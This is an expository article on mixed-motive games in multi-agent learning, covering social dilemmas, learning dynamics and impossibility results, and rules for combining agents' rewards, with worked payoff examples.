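# Mixed-motive games in multi-agent learning: conflicting incentives, collective reward and communication

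## Games in which interests partly agree and partly conflict

In a mixed-motive game, two or more agents pursue goals that partly agree and partly conflict. Two firms in a joint venture both want it to earn money, but each wants the larger share. Neighbours who share a well all want it to last, but each would like to take a little more water than the rest. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long studied such games. Researchers in multi-agent learning, the branch of machine learning that trains several agents in a shared environment, now study them too. They ask whether agents that learn by trial and error come to cooperate, what "good for the group" could mean when its members disagree, and whether it helps to let the agents communicate.

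### Agents, rewards and policies

In this field, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program moving a figure around a grid, a language model or a person in a laboratory. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each step and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Later rewards usually count for less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the agent's return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

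A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The rule may involve chance, and sometimes it has to. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, an opponent can consistently beat any policy that always makes the same choice.

The usual model for several agents is the Markov game. Littman adopted it from game theory in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), because the single-agent model then in use treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment. In a Markov game, all the agents share a set of states, and each has its own set of actions. At every step all of them act, and the current state and their joint action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent also has its own reward function, so their interests can conflict. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous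 preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) put 24 agents in a shared field of coloured berries, where eating a red berry earned some agents a reward of 2 and others only 1.

Each agent's actions affect the next state and every agent's rewards, so an agent's return depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own. With two agents, V₁(π₁, π₂) denotes agent 1's expected return when it follows policy π₁ and the other agent follows π₂. A policy π₁ that yields a high return with one π₂ may yield a low return with another.

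### Between common interest and pure conflict

Game theorists used to divide games into zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses, and all others. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) objected that this leaves out the opposite extreme, where the players want exactly the same thing. The book illustrates this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, unable to communicate, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win by getting off at the same station, whichever it is, their interests coincide and the only difficulty is making the same guess. If both win by meeting, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty wins more at another, they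 both want to meet but prefer different stations.

Schelling proposed the name "mixed-motive game" for games in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. "Mixed" describes a player's relation to the other player, which is part partnership and part competition; the player may be quite clear about their own preferences. Schelling also remarked that there was no good word for this relation, since "partner" and "opponent" each cover only half of it. Researchers in multi-agent learning have settled on "co-player".

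Plotting the outcomes of a two-player game as points, with one player's payoff on each axis, shows which kind of game it is. In a game of pure conflict, all the points lie on a line that slopes down, and in a game of pure common interest, they lie on a line that slopes up. In a mixed-motive game, the line joining at least one pair of points slopes up, and the line joining at least one other pair slopes down.

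Pure conflict is rare by this standard. There are 144 different games for two players with two actions each, if only the players' rankings of the four outcomes matter. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by joining forces against the third.

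The same activity can move along this range when the payments change. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a football team. At first the players care only about winning. They may still disagree about tactics or fail to coordinate, but each would gladly play their part in the best strategy if somebody could tell them what it was. Then the club offers a bonus for each goal to whoever scores it. Each player still wants the team to win but also wants to be the one who scores, so teammates can no longer count on a pass. Finally, the other side's manager secretly offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, which gives each player an incentive to work directly against the team.

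Suppose a goal is worth 10 to each of the eleven players, and a player with the ball has a 20% chance of scoring, while a better-placed teammate has a 50% chance. Without bonuses, passing is worth 5 to this player and shooting is worth 2. A bonus of 20 for the scorer raises the value of shooting to 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the player shoots. A bonus of 10 would raise it only to 4, and the player would still pass. Rewards can therefore differ without doing harm up to a point, which here is a bonus of 15. Now suppose the bribe for scoring an own goal is 100, and an own goal takes 10 from every player. The scorer gains 90, the other ten lose 100 between them, and the team is 10 worse off overall. No player can prevent this by refusing the bribe, because a teammate may take it first.

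### Three payoff tables

Much of the theory uses small games with one state, in which each player makes one decision. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) treats such a "matrix game" as the special case of a Markov game with a single state. A table can show the whole game. One player chooses the row, the other chooses the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

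In the prisoner's dilemma each player can cooperate or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt it takes two hunters to bring down a stag, while either can catch hares alone. Hares are worth less when both hunters go after them:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Bach or Stravinsky two people want to go to a concert together but differ in taste. The game is older than its name: according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a suite of test games for learning agents, Luce and Raiffa's textbook of 1957 called it the Battle of the Sexes. The version below, in which one concert is worth 4 and 1 and the other 2 and 2, comes from Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*:

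| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. With two agents, this means that V₁(π₁, π₂) is at least as large as V₁(π₁′, π₂) for every other policy π₁′, and the same holds for agent 2. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change can make one agent better off without making another worse off.

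Take the prisoner's dilemma cell by cell. From 3, 3 either player can move to 5 by defecting. From 5, 0 the exploited player can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Only from 1, 1 does neither player gain by switching alone, so mutual defection is the one equilibrium. It is also the one cell that is not Pareto-optimal, since both players would prefer 3, 3. (The cell with 5, 0 does count as Pareto-optimal, because any change that helps the exploited player costs the other something. It is a low bar.)

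The stag hunt has two equilibria in which the players do not randomise. Both hunt stag and get 5 each, or both hunt hares and get 1 each, and both players prefer the first. A hunter may still choose hares out of doubt that the other will hunt stag. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag gives an average payoff of 5p and hunting hares gives 3p + (1 − p), so stag is better when p is above one third. Communicating beforehand might be enough to get both to hunt stag, even if it is only cheap talk, a non-binding message that does not itself change the payoffs.

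Bach or Stravinsky also has two such equilibria, but here both are Pareto-optimal and the players rank them in opposite order. If each insists on the concert they prefer, both get nothing. In a third equilibrium, the row player chooses Bach with probability 2/3 and the column player with probability 1/3. Their expected payoffs are then 4/3 and 2/3, which is worse for both than attending either concert together. In the symmetric version of the game, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 2, 3, a coin toss that both can see is an obvious solution because it gives each player the same expected payoff without reducing the total. The asymmetric version has no such obvious solution, since Bach gives the larger total and Stravinsky the more equal split. Which is better depends on the welfare function, the rule used to score outcomes for a group.

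Two-player zero-sum games avoid these problems. Dafoe and colleagues note that equilibrium policies in such games are interchangeable, meaning that if each player picks their half of any equilibrium, the two halves still form an equilibrium. A player can also compute a policy with a guaranteed worst-case result without knowing whom they will face. That may explain why early multi-agent research focused so heavily on chess, go and two-player poker. In a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10–15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on games of conflicting interest, compared with 2% in economics papers. Pant and Yu (2026) write in *Coopetition-Gym v1* that benchmarks still cover mixed-motive games less systematically than fully cooperative or strictly competitive ones.

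### When a game is a social dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both social dilemmas, games in which what pays each agent individually can leave the group worse off. The usual definition names the four payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. T is the temptation, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the sucker's payoff, which that cooperator gets. In the form that Leibo and colleagues use, a two-player matrix game is a social dilemma if

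- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The condition that 2R exceed T + S ensures that two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns at defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma above, 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. If the temptation T were 7 instead of 5, players who took turns at defecting would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

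Greed and fear are names for differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, explicitly sets aside any claim about what the players feel. In the prisoner's dilemma table, greed is 5 − 3 = 2 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1. In the stag hunt, greed is 3 − 5 = −2, so the game has only fear. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, has greed without fear because swerving is the better choice against a driver who will not swerve.

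The remedy depends on the players' incentives. In the stag hunt, trust is enough, because a hunter who is sure that the other will go for the stag has no reason to hunt hares. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust makes things slightly worse, because a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and only 1 by defecting against a defector. The asymmetric Bach-or-Stravinsky game is not a social dilemma. Stastny and colleagues point out that neither player can gain by failing to match the other, yet both can end up with nothing if each holds out for a different good outcome.

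Leibo and colleagues applied the same inequalities to games that last many steps, which they call sequential social dilemmas. In these games, cooperating and defecting are whole policies rather than single moves.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof holds for every game that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions may leave out most of what a researcher wants to know. Macy and Flache (2002), in *Learning dynamics in social dilemmas*, observe that the Nash equilibrium cannot precisely predict the outcomes of repeated mixed-motive games and explains little about how a population moves from one equilibrium to another. Simulations with learning agents can track that movement step by step, but their results are specific to the learning rule and environment used, and further runs are needed to find out how widely they apply.

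Experiments with language models test agents that can bargain in ordinary words, though the results may depend on how the researcher phrases the game and sets the payoffs. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of such tests, another model, GPT-5.1, wrote the payoffs. In its Chicken scenarios, mutual cooperation alone had the highest combined payoff in 61% of cases and tied for the highest in a further 33%. In the remaining 6% or so, an uneven outcome was better for the pair, so a model that declined to cooperate was not necessarily harming the group. No other game in the set had this problem, but it shows why researchers need to check the payoffs before counting cooperative moves.

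In experiments with people, the experimenter can set how much money players receive but not what they care about. Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma played for cash may care what happens to the other player, in which case the cash amounts in the table are not their actual payoffs.

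## Theory of learning when rewards differ

### A moving target

An agent that learns by trial and error relies on its environment staying much the same. If agent 2 keeps its policy fixed, standard single-agent methods can find agent 1's best reply. If agent 2 also learns, agent 1's best reply keeps changing, which researchers call non-stationarity.

In the stag hunt from the previous section, suppose agent 2 hunts stag in 60% of the first hundred rounds and 10% of the next hundred. At the overall rate of 35%, agent 1 would earn an average of 1.75 from stag and 1.70 from hares, so stag looks slightly better. But against agent 2's current policy, stag earns an average of 0.5 and hares 1.2. Many learning programs train repeatedly on stored experience, and Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this experience comes from a combination of policies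 that no longer exists. Agent 1 also causes some of the change, because if it turns to hares, agent 2 has even less reason to go back to stag.

Non-stationarity may be useful. Du and colleagues describe an argument that a growing population of learners can push an agent off a plateau, because the others' changing behaviour forces it to try something new.

### Whose return goes up

Many learning methods follow a gradient. They estimate how a small change in the policy would change the return, then move the policy in the direction that raises the return. When all agents share one reward, they are all trying to increase the same function, so a small step that helps one agent helps them all. Each agent may still struggle to tell whether its own action produced the reward, which is known as the credit-assignment problem.

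With different rewards this can fail even in the prisoner's dilemma. Let agent 1 cooperate with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Weighting each payoff by the probability of its cell gives agent 1 an expected return of

V₁ = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

The slope of V₁ in p is −(1 + q). By symmetry V₂ = 1 − q + 4p − pq, so the returns sum to 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq, and the slope of this sum in p is 3 − 2q. At q = 0.5, the slope is −1.5 for V₁ and +2 for the sum. If agent 1 lowers p by 0.1, it gains 0.15 and agent 2 loses 0.35. Agent 1's change is correct for its own reward but lowers the sum by 0.2.

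The two slopes have opposite signs for every q between 0 and 1, so a better starting point would not help. If both agents start at 0.5 and each moves by a tenth of its own slope per step, their probabilities of cooperating fall to 0.35 and then to about 0.22. Their combined return falls from 4.5 to 3.9 and then to 3.2.

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* that when each agent follows its own gradient, there is in general no single function that they all climb, and so no reason to expect them to settle. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception. Both agents climb the function −p − q − pq, whose slope is −(1 + q) in p and −(1 + p) in q. Game theorists call such a function a potential. It is lowest at mutual cooperation, where the combined return is 6, and highest at mutual defection, where the combined return is 2. The agents therefore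 settle on the outcome with the lowest combined return in the table.

### Learning that goes round in circles

In other games the learners never settle. Lloyd Shapley published the classic example in 1964, and Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, name it as the start of a long line of similar results. One version of the game has these payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
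|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Centre | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both players want to avoid the diagonal, where neither earns anything. In every other cell, one player gets 1 and the other gets 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each of the three actions with equal probability and earns 1/3 on average.

Suppose the players start at Top and Middle. The column player earns 0 and would do better with Right. After that switch, the row player prefers Centre, then the column player prefers Left, the row player Bottom, the column player Middle and the row player Top, which returns them to the start.

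Averaging over past play does not stop the cycle. In fictitious play, each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. If the players keep their current action in a tie, they stay in the successive cells for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds. Because the runs keep growing, the latest one always makes up a large share of the history, so the frequencies keep swinging too. As a pair, the players do better than at the equilibrium. They never land on the diagonal, so they earn a combined 1 in every round, compared with an average of 2/3 at the equilibrium.

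A game with continuous choices shows the rotation more plainly. Agent 1 picks a number x and earns xy, while agent 2 picks y and earns −xy. The slopes of their rewards with respect to their own choices are y and −x, and following them moves the agents around the equilibrium at (0, 0) rather than towards it. Garrido-Merchán calculates the result for agents that start at (1, 1) and move by a tenth of their slopes at each step. After 200 steps, their distance from the equilibrium grows from 1.41 to 3.83. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. If the agents instead take a trial step, measure the slopes there and apply them at the original point, the distance shrinks to 0.52. Other learning rules anticipate how a co-player will learn.

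Balduzzi and colleagues separate this rotation from the part of learning that behaves like a shared objective. They form a matrix that records how each agent's slope changes when any agent's parameters change. With two agents and one parameter each, let b be the change in agent 1's slope per unit of agent 2's parameter, and c the change in agent 2's slope per unit of agent 1's. The symmetric part of the matrix contains the average, (b + c)/2, and each agent's effect on its own slope. The antisymmetric part contains half the difference, (b − c)/2, and produces the rotation.

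| Game | b | c | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Returns xy and −xy | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game has a potential and the agents climb it. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, a quantity stays constant as the agents learn, and they tend to circle. Most games have both parts. Agents can still settle when the antisymmetric part is not zero, and its size depends on the units of reward. For example, doubling agent 2's payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky would not change what agent 2 prefers, but it would raise c to 6 and make the antisymmetric part zero.

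The split applies to the matrix at each point, not to the game itself. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* that a game cannot in general be written as the sum of a potential game and a purely rotational one. They offer two other decompositions, each with one exact and one approximate component. In the component that replaces pure rotation, gradient learners may drift to infinity or, under further conditions, keep returning close to where they started.

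Balduzzi and colleagues also used the antisymmetric part to correct the agents' gradients and steer them towards stable points. A stable point can still be bad for the group. The prisoner's dilemma has no antisymmetric part, so the correction is zero and the agents still learn to defect. In *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on a two-player game with continuous actions. Agents that followed their individual gradients, with or without this correction, ended at unstable points or local maxima of the combined reward. Following the gradient of the combined reward led to the social optimum, but this method ignored player 1's interests, and player 1's reward rose and fell along the way.

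### No rule for every game

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no "uncoupled" learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Most independent learners meet this condition because they have no access to their co-players' rewards. The theorem holds even for games with only one equilibrium, and it does not assume that players are rational or try to improve their payoffs.

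One of their proofs uses three players in a circle. Each has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. At the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 0.5. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can move the equilibrium to 0.52 for player 1 and leave it at 0.5 for the other two. A rule that always converges must leave player 1 at rest there. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest at 0.52 in the original game when the other two are at 0.5. Player 1 therefore has no direct pull back towards 0.5, and the same argument applies to the others. A stable equilibrium would need these direct pulls to add up to a net pull back, but they add up to zero, so some small disturbance must grow.

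The proof assumes that players adjust smoothly in continuous time, without randomness and with no memory beyond the current strategies. Dropping some of these assumptions changes the result. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. Even without the longer memory, failures may be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, with enough players relative to the number of actions, a simple rule leads to such an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. However, researchers choose social dilemmas for their structure, so a particular dilemma could be one of the exceptions.

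*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some games no continuous, deterministic and memoryless learning rule converges to the Nash equilibria, even if the agents know each other's payoffs. Its example is a three-by-three game whose equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all strategies does not, no continuous process can bring every starting point to the loop. The theorem uses a strict definition of convergence, in which the equilibria must be exactly the points to which the process can keep returning, even if tiny errors disturb it. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the result also holds for approximate equilibria in which each player could gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies.

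The loop of exact equilibria depends on numerical coincidences that almost any small change in the payoffs would destroy. Without such coincidences, a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it always works. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the real obstacle is then the difficulty of computing each step. To take one step of that rule, the players must in effect already have found the equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. They conjecture that any rule that always converges has steps that are too hard to compute, unless finding equilibria is easy. They have proved versions of this only for two families of rules, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty.

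These theorems rule out a learning rule that is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game. Some rules reliably reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and potential games, but none is guaranteed to do so in all mixed-motive games. Where learning does converge, as in the prisoner's dilemma, it may converge on a bad outcome.

### Doing well on average

One approach is to require something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the co-player's actual moves. Under a no-regret rule, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the co-player does. One such rule, multiplicative weights, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far.

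If all agents use no-regret rules, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions from which no agent could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is one, but there are often others. The guarantee applies only to the average over time, so the agents' current policies may keep cycling.

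This can be just as bad for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates in a round would have earned at least 1 more by defecting against the same move. If it cooperates in a fraction f of rounds, its average regret is at least f, so a no-regret learner must eventually almost stop cooperating. This happens because the regret calculation holds the other player's moves fixed. Suppose an agent cooperates in every round with a partner who copies its previous move, and so earns 3 each time. Constant defection against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5 per round, so the agent's regret is 2 per round, even though the partner would have defected from the second round on.

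In some games, the harm from self-interest is limited. Garrido-Merchán describes traffic that can take either a road that always costs each traveller 1 or a road whose cost equals the share of traffic on it. Self-interested travellers all take the second road, at a cost of 1 each, whereas an even split would lower the average cost to 0.75. In this kind of routing game, with costs that rise linearly, a theorem by Roughgarden bounds the average cost for no-regret learners at 4/3 of the optimum. The prisoner's dilemma has no such bound, because raising the payoffs for mutual cooperation and for temptation together can make the pair's loss from mutual defection arbitrarily large.

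### Repetition adds equilibria

Repeated play lets agents respond to each other if their policies can depend on past moves. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the co-player defects and then defects forever. If both agents use it in the prisoner's dilemma, each earns 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − γ) with discount factor γ. An agent that defects instead earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more.

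Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move, punishes defection more mildly and sustains cooperation only if γ is at least 2/3. At γ = 0.6, an agent facing it earns 7.5 by always cooperating and 7.81 by alternating between defection and cooperation. The discount factor and the agents' memory, which the experimenter sets, therefore partly determine whether cooperation can be an equilibrium. Even when γ meets the threshold, learners may not find the cooperative equilibrium.

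Repeating the game does not make cooperation the only equilibrium. In this game, either agent can secure at least 1 per round by defecting. Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 version of the folk theorem implies that sufficiently patient agents can sustain any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives both of them more than 1. The theorem assumes that everyone sees all past moves and that the agents share a source of random numbers. The agents can therefore sustain steady cooperation, in which each gets 3 per round. They can also sustain an arrangement in which agent 2 always cooperates and agent 1 defects every other round, so that agent 1 averages 4 and agent 2 averages 1.5. Agent 2 accepts this because the alternative is permanent defection, which is itself an equilibrium and gives each agent only 1 per round.

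Agents may learn an equilibrium for reasons that have little to do with the group's welfare. Garrido-Merchán analyses a stag hunt in which each agent gets 4 if both hunt stag, 1 if it hunts stag alone, and 3 if it hunts hares. The agents take turns revising their choices, and pick the better reply except for occasional mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, the agents spend almost all their time hunting hares, because stag is the better choice only if the other agent hunts it more than two thirds of the time. The same rule leads to stag in the previous section's stag hunt, where that threshold is one third.

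Another difficulty is that agents trained separately may learn strategies from different equilibria. Suppose agent 1 expects to defect every other round, agent 2 expects steady cooperation, and both punish any departure with permanent defection. Both cooperate in round one. Agent 1 defects in round two, which agent 2 treats as a breach, so agent 2 defects from round three onwards. Agent 1 treats that as a breach too, and from round four both defect permanently and earn 1 each per round. Both would have earned more if they had shared either equilibrium.

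## Theory of combining several rewards into one

Agents that learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can still receive very different returns. A researcher needs a rule for combining these returns into one score to judge which outcome is best for the group, or to train every agent on a single reward. Reasonable rules rank outcomes differently, and some rankings change when only the units of one agent's reward change.

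### Four rules for choosing an outcome

Much of the theory goes back to a 1950 paper on bargaining by John Nash. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes Nash's model. Two players can reach a certain set of payoffs by agreeing, and they get the disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂ otherwise. They may also agree on a lottery, such as a coin toss between two concerts, and each player values the lottery at the average payoff that player would get from it. An agent's gain is its return minus its disagreement payoff.

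| Rule | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest sum, V₁ + V₂ |
| Egalitarian | The largest minimum gain, min(V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂), among Pareto-optimal outcomes |
| Nash | The largest product of gains, (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The Pareto-optimal outcome at which both agents get the same fraction of their best possible gain |

The Nash rule is a different idea from the Nash equilibrium, although both come from the same person.

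In the asymmetric Bach-or-Stravinsky game, going to Bach together gives the two players payoffs of 4 and 1, going to Stravinsky together gives 2 and 2, and failing to meet gives both zero. If the players agree on a lottery that selects Bach with probability p, their expected payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The sum, 4 + p, is highest when they always go to Bach, and the minimum, 2 − p, is highest when they always go to Stravinsky. The product, 4 + 2p − 2p², is highest at p = 1/2, so the Nash rule selects a fair coin, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects the same coin here, because the players' best possible gains are 4 and 2 and the coin gives each player three quarters of their best.

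The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family, as Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. The score is calculated by raising each return to a power q, averaging the results and taking the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As q approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as q falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. For every q below 1, the score rises when a better-off agent gives some of its return to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. If the players have to pick one concert without a lottery, Bach scores higher for every q above 0 and Stravinsky for every q below 0. At q = 0 they tie, because 4 × 1 = 2 × 2.

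### Which conditions each rule meets

One way to choose between the rules is to list conditions a good rule should meet. The table is for two agents that can use lotteries.

| Condition | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is Pareto-optimal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swapping the agents' labels makes no difference (impartiality) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
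| Rescaling one agent's rewards makes no difference | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing outcomes that the rule did not choose makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody loses when new outcomes become possible | No | Yes, if equal gains are Pareto-optimal | No | No |
| Nobody loses when new outcomes become possible but each agent's best possible gain stays the same | No | Yes, if equal gains are Pareto-optimal | No | Yes |

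Stastny and colleagues give a similar table, in which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also meets the condition that new outcomes leave no player worse off. The concert game is a counterexample to this. Suppose only Stravinsky is on at first, so every rule gives each player 2. Adding a Bach concert lowers the column player's payoff to 1 under the utilitarian rule and to 1.5 under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Only the egalitarian rule keeps it at 2.

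The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does pass the weaker test in the last row. Suppose two agents can reach payoffs of (4, 0), (0, 4) or (3, 3), and get 0 each if they disagree. All four rules choose (3, 3). If an outcome of (4, 2.8) is added, each agent's best possible payoff is still 4. The Nash rule switches to the new outcome because the product of its payoffs is 11.2, compared with 9 for (3, 3), and agent 2 loses 0.2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead mixes the new outcome with (0, 4) and gives each agent about 3.08. Kalai and Kalai (2011) mention the Nash rule's lack of monotonicity as the criticism that led Kalai and Smorodinsky to propose their rule in 1975.

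The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also has a drawback, because its result depends on outcomes that nobody chooses. If the concert hall limits Bach to half of all evenings, the fair coin is still available and the Nash rule still selects it. But the limit lowers the row player's best possible payoff from 4 to 3, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now sets the chance of Bach at 2/7.

Nash proved that only the product rule meets the first four conditions together. Kıbrıs gives a short proof, which starts by rescaling the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1). Every reachable outcome must then have a sum of at most 2, since otherwise a lottery between (1, 1) and a small chance of the exception would have a higher product than (1, 1). Kıbrıs then enlarges the set of outcomes to a symmetric triangle under the line where the payoffs add up to 2.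 In the triangle, impartiality and Pareto-optimality leave only (1, 1). By the other two conditions, the same outcome is still chosen after the extra outcomes are removed and the rescaling is undone.

The Nash rule still favours the stronger bargainer. If the row player's payoff from failing to meet were 1 instead of 0, the rule would raise the chance of Bach from 1/2 to 3/4, because the row player would have less to lose from disagreement.

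### The units of reward

Multiplying the column player's rewards by 3 doesn't change how this player ranks the concerts and lotteries, but the two players' rewards are now 4 and 3 for Bach, and 2 and 6 for Stravinsky. The sums are 7 and 8, so the utilitarian rule switches from Bach to Stravinsky. The egalitarian rule switches from always choosing Stravinsky to a lottery with an 80% chance of Bach, which gives each player an expected reward of 3.6. The Nash rule still recommends the fair coin, because the product of the players' rewards triples for every outcome.

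Adding the agents' rewards treats a gain of 1 for one agent as making up for a loss of 1 for another. The agents' choices cannot show whether this is right, since tripling an agent's rewards does not change its best policies. Taking the minimum instead requires judging which agent is worse off. Multiplying the agents' gains compares only proportions, so doubling one agent's gain makes up for halving the other's, whatever the units.

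Whether an impartial welfare function must prefer one outcome to another can depend on the units of each player's rewards. Stastny and colleagues describe a version of the concert game with equilibrium payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), and argue that no impartial welfare function would favour the second. An impartial function values (1, 11) and (11, 1) equally, and (11, 1) is worse for both players than (15, 10). But if the column player's rewards are rescaled by a factor of two, the equilibrium payoffs become (15, 20) and (1, 22). Swapping the second pair gives (22, 1), which is no longer worse for both players, so the argument fails.

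The outcome of the Nash rule depends on the shape of each payoff function but not on its scale. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1, and both get 0 if the talks fail. If the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, the rule sets the tariff at 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoff doesn't change the tariff. If the candidate is averse to risk, with a payoff of √t instead of t, the tariff falls to 1/3, which is a worse deal for the candidate even though the negotiation involves no gambles.

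### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The best argument for adding returns together is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates it for reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes that the agents and the group each rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every agent is. The group's score must then be a constant plus a weighted sum of the agents' returns, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, with the same weights in every situation.

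The theorem depends most on the assumption that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility. If such a group finds two options equally good, it must find a coin toss between them exactly as good as either. The Nash product violates this requirement in the concert game, where each concert scores 4 and the coin toss scores 4.5. A defender of the theorem can argue that once the coin has landed, the players are at one of the two concerts, which is no better for having been chosen by chance. Anyone who thinks that giving both players a fair chance has value in itself has to reject the assumption, and then the theorem does not apply.

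The theorem also does not determine the weights. If the row player has a weight of 1 and the column player has a weight of w, Bach scores 4 + w and Stravinsky scores 2 + 2w. Bach therefore scores higher when w is below 2, and Stravinsky when it is above 2. At exactly 2, both concerts and every lottery between them tie. The players can therefore accept Harsanyi's theorem and still disagree about which concert to attend. Tripling the column player's rewards has the same effect as tripling w.

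The weights need not be positive. Pitis deliberately keeps the indifference condition weak, so that when everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the group may prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants. A stronger condition, under which the group must favour anything that helps one agent and harms none, makes every weight positive.

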